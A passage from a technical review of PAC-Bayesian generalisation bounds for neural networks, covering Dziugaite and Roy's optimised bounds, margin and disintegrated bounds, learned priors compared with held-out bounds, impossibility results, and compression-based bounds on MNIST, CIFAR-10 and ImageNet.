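The noise can differ between weights. A weight that has not moved adds nothing to the KL divergence if it tolerates the full noise of the prior, but adds 1.8 nats if it tolerates only a tenth of that noise. Ten thousand such weights would add 18,000 nats. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a useful bound only if the training loss is insensitive to noise in nearly all of them.

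### The first useful bounds for large networks

Langford and Caruana used this idea in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001) to bound the error of neural networks. After training, they measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by more than a set amount, such as one percentage point. They added noise to each weight in proportion to that tolerance, then scaled all the noise together to keep the noisy training error close to the original. The resulting bounds improved on the best bounds for deterministic networks by at least an order of magnitude, but the networks had only two hidden units.

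Testing one weight at a time does not work for large networks, because a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead found the noise levels by gradient descent on the bound. They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Their networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. They first trained each network to near-perfect training accuracy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method.

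The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. Centring it on zero gave much worse bounds. Dziugaite and Roy attribute this to the network's symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so many distant sets of weights compute the same function. Random initialisation picks out one of these equivalent sets, and training probably stays near it.

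The posterior was a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for every weight. Starting from the SGD solution, the researchers adjusted these means and variances, along with the variance of the prior, over 200,000 steps. The objective was a smooth upper bound on the noisy training error, plus the square-root complexity term. They estimated its gradient at each step from one random draw of the weights.

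Adjusting the prior's variance would normally break the rule that the prior must not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this with a union bound, as Langford and Caruana had done. They fixed in advance an infinite list of candidate variances, each about 1% smaller than the one before, and gave the j-th candidate a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability. These shares add up to one, so the bound holds for all the candidates at once. After optimising, they rounded the variance to a value on the list. At their starting variance, the union bound adds about 12 nats, which is negligible beside a KL divergence of thousands.

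They could not compute the noisy training error exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many networks. They estimated it from 150,000 random draws of the weights and added a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for sampling error. The final figures use the relative-entropy form and the actual error rate. Each bound holds with probability 96.5%, allowing for the chance that either the sampling margin or the PAC-Bayesian bound fails.

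| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error | Test error | Noisy training error | Noisy test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
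| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

To the researchers' knowledge, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. For comparison, the researchers tracked a bound based on Rademacher complexity and the size of the weights while a similar network trained. This bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance.

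The bounds are still about five to seven times the randomised network's test error, and they guarantee nothing about the SGD network, whose test error is about half that of the randomised network. Optimising the bound also moved the centre of the posterior away from the SGD weights. Dziugaite and Roy checked that the SGD weights were still closer to the centre than any of 10,000 random draws, measuring distance in standard deviations of the noise. But with 471,000 weights, a typical draw is nearly 700 standard deviations from the centre, so the SGD weights could pass this check even after a considerable shift.

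### Random labels and larger networks

The network trained on random labels had a KL divergence 39 times that of the same architecture trained on true labels. The complexity term for the random-label network alone was 135.2%. The bound therefore distinguishes learning from memorisation, which a bound that depends only on the class of networks cannot do.

That figure is large partly because the optimisation failed to find a better posterior. A posterior equal to the prior would have had a KL divergence of zero and a noisy training error of about 50%, giving a bound of about 52%, close to the true error rate of 50%. Gradient descent on the bound started from weights that had memorised the labels, and it stopped at a noisy training error of 11.2%, far from this solution. The reported value of a bound therefore depends on how well the researchers optimised the posterior, as well as on the network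 and the data.

Among the networks trained on true labels, the bound did not follow the test error. The network with the lowest bound, 16.1%, ties for the highest test error, 1.8%, and the three-layer network has the lowest test error but the second-highest bound. The noisy test errors are a fairer comparison because they are what the bounds limit, but they range only from 3.2% to 3.5%. With 10,000 test images, each has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the networks hardly differ on this measure.

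The bounds nevertheless ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Noisy training error was almost constant, so nearly all of this variation came from the KL divergence, which was largest for the network with the most weights. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that part of the increase may come from symmetries the prior does not remove. A layer of 600 hidden units has 600! equivalent orderings, and accounting for all of them could reduce the KL divergence by at most ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, but nobody knew how to compute the actual reduction.

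### Training on the bound from the start

Dziugaite and Roy trained each network in the ordinary way before optimising its bound. Others use the bound as the training objective from the start. With Gaussian distributions, this amounts to ordinary training with random noise in the weights and a penalty on their distance from the initial values. The bound determines the strength of both, which an engineer would otherwise tune by hand.

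Zhang and colleagues, whose bound for losses without a maximum appeared in the previous section, made the most extensive comparison covered here. They trained convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10 and reached test accuracies of 85.5%, 88.3% and 87.6%, compared with 83.5%, 85.4% and 86.0% for the best earlier PAC-Bayesian objective they tried.

They also compared their method with ordinary training on five larger architectures, without data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the version with a separate prior variance for each layer came within one percentage point of tuned SGD on every architecture. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 2.2 points worse to 4.9 points better. The comparison somewhat favoured SGD, because the researchers chose its settings by test accuracy.

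But the bound does not guarantee these accuracies. Minimising it often left the training accuracy below 100%, so Zhang and colleagues added a second stage that drops the KL penalty but keeps the noise. The difference between training and test accuracy was very small in the first stage and grew in the second. They then made predictions using the mean weights without noise, and the bound does not cover that network.

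Training runs where the guarantee holds give much weaker results. The CIFAR-10 bounds of 74% to 76% in the previous section came from training on a bound with a prior that used no data. So a PAC-Bayesian objective can train a network about as well as conventional methods, even when the corresponding bound on its error is barely informative.

### Using the average as the predictor

A bound on the randomised network's loss guarantees little about the network at the centre of the posterior. A continuous posterior gives any single set of weights zero probability, so the centre could in principle be much worse than its neighbours. Jensen's inequality would rule this out if the loss were a convex function of the weights, but for neural networks it is not. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments with true labels, however, the SGD network did better than the randomised one every time.

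One solution is to deploy the average prediction of the networks in the posterior. Fortier-Dubois and colleagues do this for two-class networks in which each unit outputs either −1 or +1. They score the average output F, a number between −1 and 1, with the loss (1 − yF)/2, where y is the correct label, −1 or +1. Because this loss is linear in the output, the loss of the average prediction equals the average loss of the networks. The PAC-Bayesian bound therefore applies to the averaged predictor with no extra term.

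If a user takes the sign of F to get a definite class, the error rate is at most twice the average loss, because the loss is at least one half on any example where the sign is wrong. More data does not remove this factor of two.

The method computes the average exactly by tracking the probability of every pattern of outputs in each layer. A layer with d units has 2^d patterns, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the width, but only linearly with the depth. The implementation ran out of memory on layers wider than 13 units. Fortier-Dubois and colleagues approximate the average for wider networks by sampling patterns.

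### Margins

Neyshabur and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the single network w by requiring it to classify examples correctly by a margin. The margin of an example is the score the network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. The margin loss at level γ counts an example as an error unless its margin exceeds γ, so it is never lower than the ordinary error rate.

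Suppose that, with probability at least one half, noise in the weights changes every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The proof keeps only the draws for which this is true. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2, which has two consequences:

- If w mislabels an example, each of these noisy networks has a margin below γ/2 on it.
- If a noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on an example, w has a margin below γ on it.

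The population error of w is therefore at most the noisy networks' population margin loss at γ/2. The PAC-Bayesian bound limits this using their training margin loss at γ/2, which is at most the training margin loss of w at γ. Discarding the other draws changes the posterior and can roughly double the KL divergence. With n training examples, the result is

R(w) ≤ (training margin loss of w at γ) + 4√[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ]

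The bound no longer has a sharpness term, and the margin loss replaces the training error. At a fixed γ, the extra loss from examples with small margins does not vanish with more data. The complexity term does shrink, but for the same KL divergence it is nearly six times as large as in the square-root form. Discarding draws accounts for a factor of √2, and the rest comes from starting with an older, looser bound.

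A greater difficulty is that the noise must be harmless on every possible input, even those that never occur. To guarantee this, Neyshabur and colleagues use each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Their bound grows with the product of these norms across layers. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets this product as a limit on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its inputs.

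The proof permits very little noise, even in a favourable case. For three layers of 600 units with spectral norms of 1, inputs of length at most 1 and γ = 1, its formula allows noise of only about 0.0001 per weight, compared with about 0.05 for the prior at the start of Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation. The KL divergence is then at least 127 million nats, which makes the complexity term at least 184 with 60,000 examples. The bound would need about two billion examples to become non-vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues themselves call Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds much tighter.

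A later version by Arindam Banerjee and colleagues allows for the chance that noise changes the margin substantially. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, this adds a term that falls exponentially as the margin grows but does not shrink with more data.

### A single draw from the posterior

Another option is to draw one set of weights from the posterior and keep it. If the ordinary bound shows that the average error is at most 16.1%, then by Markov's inequality at least half of the draws have an error of no more than 32.2%.

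"Disintegrated" bounds do better by applying directly to the network drawn. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) develops a general method for deriving them. A simple version follows from the proof in the previous section. For one draw h, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training data and the draw,

kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

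The prior average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) equals the posterior average of the same quantity multiplied by P(h)/Q(h). If the prior allows weights that the posterior rules out, the posterior average can only be smaller. The posterior average therefore still has a mean of at most 2√n over training sets, and Markov's inequality gives the result.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and the new bound replaces this average with the value of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for one network. For Gaussians of equal noise, this value varies around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of √(2·KL(Q‖P)), which is 100 nats when the KL divergence is 5,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, a draw 100 nats above the average would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the 15.4% bound from the previous section. At a fixed KL divergence, this effect shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows.

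However, the guarantee no longer holds for every posterior at once. The analyst must fix in advance the procedure that turns data into a posterior, and cannot redraw freely until a good network appears. Choosing the best of ten draws, for example, would add ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The guarantee also applies to a network with noise added to its weights, so sharpness still increases the error. If noise raises the training error from 0.1% to 2.8% on average, a typical draw will have an error of about 2.8%, however much data there is.

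### The Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin and colleagues (2026) keep the posterior's mean weights, w, and work out exactly what it costs to remove the noise:

R(w) = r(w) + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + Ω

where Ω = [r(Q) − r(w)] − [R(Q) − R(w)]

The first bracket, R(Q) − r(Q), is the generalisation gap of the randomised network, which the ordinary PAC-Bayesian complexity term limits. Ω is the sharpness on the training data minus the sharpness on the population. The researchers write it in terms of the "Jensen gap", the loss at the mean weights minus the average loss. If noise raises the loss equally on new data and training data, Ω is zero and removing the noise leaves the generalisation gap unchanged, even if the network is very sharp.

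Dziugaite and Roy's table gives a rough estimate of Ω if we use the SGD network in place of the posterior mean. For the network with one layer of 600 units, noise raised the training error by 2.7 percentage points and the test error by 1.6, so Ω is about 1.1 points. For their other networks trained on true labels, Ω is between 0.8 and 1.1 points.

A guarantee needs an upper limit on Ω that uses only the training data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive one that holds for all mean weights within a chosen radius. It grows with the radius, the noise level and two measures of flatness. The first is how quickly the network's outputs change as the weights change, and the second is how quickly that rate varies. Every part of the limit is divided by √n, so it shrinks to zero with more data if the other quantities stay fixed. The direct argument for convex losses, by contrast, leaves a sharpness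 term that may not shrink to zero.

This result requires a smooth loss and, for the flatness measures, a network whose outputs are smooth in its weights. It therefore does not apply directly to the error rate or to networks with the common ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. To cover classification errors, the researchers use a smooth loss that is never below the error rate. Gradient descent can minimise this loss directly, which is an advantage over margin bounds, because the margin loss provides no useful gradient.

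For linear classifiers on MNIST, the relative-entropy version was tighter than a standard Rademacher bound at every radius tested. With a hidden layer, the optimised bound and a recent margin bound were both 1 at the true sample size. To compare how the two bounds change with width and batch size, Lemire Paquin and colleagues had to evaluate them as if there were at least six billion training examples. Even those values were optimistic, because they used the largest value seen during training in place of the worst case over all permitted weights.

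The flatness measures were more useful as a training penalty. In an eight-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in large batches, adding the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.8% to as much as 81.7%. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. The penalty helped when its calculation accounted for that rescaling or normalised each layer's weights, but it brought no meaningful improvement when computed on the raw weights.

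## Priors learned from data and what a tight bound shows

Training moves a network's weights far from their random starting point, so a prior centred at that point usually gives a KL divergence of thousands of nats. A prior centred near the trained weights would make the divergence small, but the analyst may not use the examples in the bound to choose it.

### Splitting the data

The rule covers only the examples used in the bound. An analyst with n examples can therefore set m of them aside for the prior:

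1. Train a network on the m examples and centre the prior on its weights.
2. Fit the posterior, using all n examples if desired.
3. Compute the bound on the other n − m examples, averaging the noisy training error over those alone and replacing n with n − m in the formula.

Learning the prior from part of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound, which reduces the denominator of the complexity term. If half of 60,000 examples go to the prior, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats has to fall below about 2,500 before the complexity term shrinks.

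Learning the prior from part of the training data can give a tighter bound than even the best prior that uses no data. For a fixed training procedure and the linear form of the bound, that best prior is the average of the posteriors the procedure would produce over all possible training sets. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, compared the two approaches on a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples. The step size shrank during training, so noise in the earliest examples had the most influence on the final weights. The best prior without data gave a vacuous bound on average, while a prior that used the first 24 examples gave a bound of about 0.15.

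### How tight the bounds became

Dziugaite and colleagues then applied the method to neural networks trained by SGD. They trained one network on all the data and another on only an initial portion, using the same starting weights and the same initial order of examples. They centred the posterior on the weights of the network trained on all the data, and the prior on the weights of the other. Their best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier published result they cite.

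Fitting the posterior to the bound itself gave tighter bounds. For a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, a prior centred on random weights gave a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. With a prior trained on 70% of the data, the bound fell to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network had a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%, compared with a test error of about 16% from ordinary training. The bounds kept improving until about 90% of the data was used to train the prior.

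In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained their MNIST priors on half the data and then minimised a bound to find the posterior. The table shows their results with the quadratic formula as the training objective.

| Network | Prior | Test error of network at prior's centre | KL divergence per example (nats) | Test error of randomised network | Bound |
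|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random weights | 87.9% | 0.1383 | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | Learned | 2.0% | 0.0010 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 94.8% | 0.1039 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | Learned | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With learned priors, both bounds are within one percentage point of the test error. An earlier method did much worse on the same fully connected architecture. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy learned the prior from all the data, while limiting how much any one example could influence it. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, their tightest bound was 21%, for a randomised network with a test error of 12%.

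### Good rankings between priors, reversed rankings within them

The MNIST table also shows that the second stage of training had almost no effect when the prior was learned. The randomised network had the same test error as the network at the prior's centre, and the KL divergence was almost zero. The prior was trained without the examples used to compute the bound, so when the posterior is this close to the prior, the "training error" in the bound is practically a held-out error.

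On CIFAR-10, the second stage did improve the predictor, but the bound rose. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fitted four posteriors to each prior, using objectives that gave the KL divergence different weights. These are the results for a nine-layer network whose prior used half the data and had a test error of 25.2%:

| Training objective | KL divergence per example (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
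|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | 0.0035 | 25.1% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Quadratic form | 0.0089 | 24.3% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Linear form, λ adjusted during training | 0.0611 | 21.1% | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| Objective with a reduced KL term | 1.5107 | 9.3% | 22.0% | 86.3% |

The bound ranks the four networks in the reverse order of their test errors. Training error ranks them correctly, but the growth of the complexity term outweighs the differences in training error. The same reversal occurs for all six combinations of depth (9, 13 or 15 layers) and prior (trained on 50% or 70% of the data). Some of the differences in test error are only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, too small to mean much alone, but their direction is the same every time.

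Across the six combinations, by contrast, the bound ranks the networks perfectly by loss when all six are trained with the same objective, whether square-root, quadratic or linear. The test error of the network at the prior's centre, before any PAC-Bayesian training, gives the same ranking. The bound therefore follows the loss when the quality of the prior varies, but moves in the opposite direction when the prior is fixed and the posterior moves further from it.

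Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue for choosing models by their bounds, citing an experiment in which they trained more than 600 convolutional networks on a tenth of MNIST. They varied six settings, including the learning rate, the dropout rate and the scale of the prior. The bound had a clear positive correlation with the randomised network's test error, with more scatter at high values. But the priors were learned from data, and several of the settings changed how good those priors were. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because the bound includes what is effectively a held-out error.

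### What the best possible bound depends on

Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that the prior has to do this much of the work. Their argument has four steps.

Most PAC-Bayesian bounds depend on only two properties of the posterior, its average training loss and its divergence from the prior. Some of the others also use the variance of the loss.

Second, the bound never falls when either number rises. The divergence also has a convexity property, which the KL divergence satisfies.

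Third, the lowest possible bound depends only on how training loss is distributed under the prior. Redistributing a posterior's probability among networks with the same training loss, in proportion to the prior, leaves the average training loss unchanged and, by convexity, cannot increase the divergence. The best posterior therefore weights networks with the same training loss in proportion to the prior, and finding it only requires choosing how much probability to give each loss value.

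Fourth, moving prior probability from networks with high training loss to networks with low training loss never makes this lowest bound worse. A low bound therefore requires enough prior probability on networks that fit the data well.

In their two-predictor example, where the bound was 0.062, the prior puts half its probability on a perfect predictor and half on one that is wrong half the time, so the average training loss under the prior is 0.25. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with a training loss of 0.10 has a much lower average loss but a higher bound, 0.155. The bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to predictors with losses near the bottom of the range, and it rises only logarithmically as that probability falls. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 on the perfect predictor would be enough to beat 0.155, since the bound at the same λ of 100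 would be −ln(0.001)/100 + 0.055, or 0.124.

### How much prior probability a 1.5% guarantee needs

Picard-Weibel and colleagues apply the argument to MNIST, with 60,000 examples, δ = 0.035 and a target guarantee of G = 1.5%. Suppose the prior gives probability q to networks with a training error below some threshold slightly above G. In the most favourable case, these networks make no errors and the rest are exactly at the threshold. For the linear form to reach G, q must be at least about exp(−λG + λ²/(8n))/δ. This is smallest at λ = 4nG = 3,600, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ, or about 5 in 100 billion. Their theorem, which holds for every λ, is weaker by a factor of about ten and requires the prior to give a probability above 5 in a trillion to networks with a training error below about 1.65%.

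They compare this requirement with some deliberately simple priors. Guessing every label independently would reach such a low error with probability below 10^−50,000. A prior that always sorts the images into the ten correct groups but assigns the digit names at random would name every group correctly with probability 1/10!, or about 3 in 10 million, which is enough to meet the requirement. A prior that sorts them into 20 groups of equal size, each containing a single digit, and labels each group at random would succeed with probability about 10^−20, which is far too small.

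The 5-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on the formula used for the bound. For the 20-group prior, a posterior concentrated on the correct labelling has a KL divergence of 46 nats. The linear form then gives a bound of about 2.0% at best, but the relative-entropy form gives 0.09%. With no training errors, the relative-entropy form can reach 1.5% with a divergence of nearly 900 nats, which corresponds to a prior probability of about 10^−390. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter formulas would require less prior probability, but do not calculate how much less. Their general argument still applies to the relative-entropy form, which most experiments use, because that form also depends on the distribution of training loss, but the 5-in-a-trillion figure has little relevance to it.

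### Why the KL divergence need not grow with the network

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 can have a smaller KL divergence, even though they have more weights that can move. When they used half the data for the prior and trained with the quadratic objective, the divergence per example fell from 0.0089 nats with 9 layers and about 6 million weights to 0.0042 with 13 layers and 10 million. It rose slightly, to 0.0053, with 15 layers and 13 million. They suggest that individual updates may be shorter in a higher-dimensional space.

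Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain this differently. For the best posterior, the KL divergence equals the divergence between two distributions over loss values, which are single numbers however many weights the network has. The priors learned for the deeper networks were also better. When a prior already puts most of its probability on good networks, shifting more onto them reduces the average loss only a little, so the best trade-off between loss and divergence has a smaller divergence. A prior that uses no data may instead put more probability on bad functions as the network gets larger, which would raise the divergence. This is consistent with Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST results, where the largest network had the largest divergence.

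The explanation covers only the best posterior, while the experiments used Gaussians. In *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, Ujváry (2023) estimated the difference between the bounds for the two on MNIST and related datasets, using approximate samples from the Gibbs posterior. The estimated optimal bounds were tighter than the Gaussian ones in every setup, but by less for deeper networks. These estimates depend on the sampling having worked well, which diagnostics can support but not prove.

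### The comparison with held-out data

If the examples in the bound were not used to train the prior, an analyst could use a simpler method: stop after training the prior, test that network on those examples, and add a margin for sampling error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared this held-out bound with the published PAC-Bayesian bound in 14 cases, eight from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and six from a related study, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021). The held-out bound was tighter in 13 cases. The table gives five of the 14.

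| Dataset | Test error of prior's network | Held-out bound | PAC-Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Electricity | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of data for prior | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

The PAC-Bayesian bound includes the KL divergence and the ln(2√n) term, which a held-out bound on one network does not. It is therefore tighter than the held-out bound only if the posterior reduces the error by enough to offset both terms. This happened only on Electricity.

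The comparison is partly hypothetical, because it uses the network's published test error in place of its error on the examples used to compute the bound. It also uses 30,000 or 18,000 examples for the CIFAR-10 bounds, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 25,000 or 15,000. With the correct counts, the held-out bounds rise by about a tenth of a percentage point and are still tighter.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compared bounds based on learned priors with a simple held-out bound on the prior. They argue that a learned-prior bound that is not much stronger than the held-out bound explains only that the prior already had a low validation error. García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their CIFAR-10 experiments because they considered the method equivalent to a more complicated train–test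 split.

PAC-Bayesian bounds should have an advantage on very small datasets, because setting examples aside for testing hurts training more when there are few of them. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong and colleagues (2021) studied artificial one-dimensional problems with around 30 examples, and optimised both the prior and the form of the bound. The PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with a commonly used held-out bound, but looser than the best held-out bounds.

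### Does a tight bound explain generalisation?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayesian bounds with learned priors show that a network generalises but do not explain why, because the network trained in the first stage must already do well on new data.

In principle, PAC-Bayesian bounds have an advantage over held-out bounds because the posterior can learn from all the examples, but the tightest bounds make little use of this. On MNIST, the fully connected randomised network had a test error of 2.0%, while ordinary training with only 4% of the examples set aside for tuning gave 1.5%. If a fresh set of 2,400 examples showed the same 1.5% error, a held-out bound would guarantee about 2.3%, compared with 2.8% for the PAC-Bayesian bound. For the convolutional network, the two guarantees would be about equal. On CIFAR-10, the posteriors that gained most from the remaining data had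 the worst bounds.

Dziugaite and colleagues make a stronger reply. They agree that anyone who only wants a tight guarantee should hold out a small test set, but argue that a bound with a learned prior can also reveal how stable the training procedure is. In their SGD experiments, a network trained on part of the data predicted the final weights fairly well, even though nothing in the training objective held the weights close to the prior. This is a finding about SGD that a test error cannot provide. That bound was 11%, though, and the much tighter ones come from training that explicitly penalises distance from the prior, so their small divergence is partly a result of the objective. Stability also explains only why the final network performs like the earlier one, not why the earlier one generalises.

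The criticism is weaker when the prior uses no data but encodes real structure, such as a preference for networks that compress well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that a tight bound then shows that the prior favours good networks when the data contain a pattern to learn, but they credit the idea of compression rather than the PAC-Bayesian theorem. That seems right but incomplete, because the theorem also lets us test the proposed explanation by computing a bound that could have turned out vacuous. A prior fitted to half the data doesn't test any such explanation.

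### When no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population loss for every training algorithm and every data distribution. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, they prove that some kinds of bound cannot be uniformly tight.

Their main result covers any bound computed only from the training set, the learned network and the class of possible networks. It applies when the number of examples n is at most half the VC dimension d. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and suppose training returns a labelling h that fits the n examples. In one case, h is the true labelling and the algorithm favours it, so the population loss is zero. In another, the algorithm picked h at random from all the labellings that fit, so h is wrong on about half of the inputs missing from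 the training set, a loss of about 1/4 or more. The training set and h can be identical in both cases, so the bound has the same value in both and must differ from at least one of the two losses by about 1/8 or more. The same problem arises for a large share of algorithms and distributions.

For the same reason, no measure computed from these ingredients can rank the two situations correctly. The result therefore limits both tracking and tightness when a comparison covers arbitrary algorithms and data, but it does not rule out good tracking among networks trained in similar ways on one dataset.

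In Gastpar and colleagues' view, the result covers:

- bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity
- bounds based on margins or the size of the weights
- PAC-Bayesian bounds with a fixed prior
- measures of sharpness

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds belong on this list. They leave out the learned-prior bounds of Dziugaite and colleagues, which they class as dependent on both the algorithm and the distribution. These bounds can be tight, but Gastpar and colleagues consider them about as informative as a validation set.

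A second theorem covers bounds that use a complete description of the training algorithm. If the algorithm learns certain families of problems well, no such bound can reliably estimate its loss on some other problems. In one family with 11 classes, based on modular arithmetic, any estimate is off by about 0.45 or more with probability above 0.4, over random choices of problem and training set. The theorem applies to algorithms with a particular kind of bias towards some of these problems. Some neural networks can learn the two-class version, but image classifiers may have little in common with those networks.

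Neither theorem shows that a particular bound on a particular network is loose. A bound needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm to be tight in general, and Gastpar and colleagues ask researchers to state that assumption. They suggest that Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST bounds might rely on an unstated assumption that SGD usually finds a flat minimum close to its starting point on data like MNIST.

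## Bounds from compressed networks and language models

An analyst can build knowledge into a prior without looking at any data. One common choice, a version of Occam's razor, gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. The KL divergence then becomes the file size of the compressed network. Researchers have used this idea to compute bounds for much larger networks than in the previous sections, including language models with 70 billion weights.

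### From file size to KL divergence

Suppose the analyst fixes a code in advance that gives each network in some large set its own string of bits. Let ℓ(h) be the length of the string for network h, and let the prior probability of h be proportional to m(ℓ(h)) × 2^−ℓ(h), where m is any probability distribution over lengths. At most 2^ℓ networks can have strings of length ℓ, so these values sum to at most 1. Scaling them up to sum to exactly 1 can only raise each one. If the posterior puts all its probability on h, its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(h)), and therefore

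KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/m(ℓ(h)))

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) uses this form. Each bit of description adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The last term is small, adding only about 50 nats even if m is uniform over all lengths up to 2^72 bits.

A network that fits in 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits, has a KL divergence of about 2,160 nats, plus about 16 for the last term with a better choice of m. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, K is 0.036, and the relative-entropy form gives a bound of 11.6% for a training error of 4%. By contrast, storing 431,000 weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 9.6 million nats and give no useful bound.

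A posterior on a single network involves no noise, so the bound applies to an ordinary deterministic network. However, it covers only the compressed network and not the original, which is usually more accurate.

### The first bound for ImageNet

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues derived bounds from compressibility earlier in 2018, but Zhou and colleagues list them as vacuous even on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues instead compressed networks with standard tools and measured the resulting files. For ImageNet, they removed 67% of the weights from MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and rounded the rest to a few values, which left a file of 452 KiB.

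They then added noise to the remaining weights. If slightly different weights work equally well, the bound can leave out the bits needed to specify their exact values. This reduced the effective size to 350 KiB, or about 2 million nats.

The noisy network had a training error of 35%, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. The pruned network's validation error was 40%. The bound was far from tight, but it was the first non-vacuous one for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues used a sharper formula of Catoni's that is close to the relative-entropy form. With K at about 1.6 nats, the square-root form would have given a vacuous bound of more than 120%.

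On MNIST, their bound was 46% for a network with an effective size of 6.23 KiB. They estimated that shrinking the ImageNet file tenfold, to 30 KiB, would make the bound sharp for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error. The relative-entropy form gives about 32% in that case.

### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues produced much smaller files in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). Their method has four steps:

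1. Generate random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix A with d columns, using a seed chosen in advance.
2. Train only a list w of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Aw.
3. Round each number in w to one of a few learned levels, often seven, and keep training so that the network adapts to the rounding.
4. Store the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common levels.

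Anyone with the seed can rebuild θ₀ and A, so only w counts towards the file size. For MNIST, w had d = 1,000 entries. Each entry had seven possible values and needed at most 2.8 bits, so w takes about 2,800 bits. Overheads such as the list of levels bring the total to about 3,100. The researchers could also try several values of d and keep the best, because choosing among eight settings adds only three bits to the description.

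The table shows their bounds with priors that used no data. The last column gives the compressed network's approximate training error, worked out backwards from the bound and the file size using the relative-entropy form.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound | Implied training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 32% |
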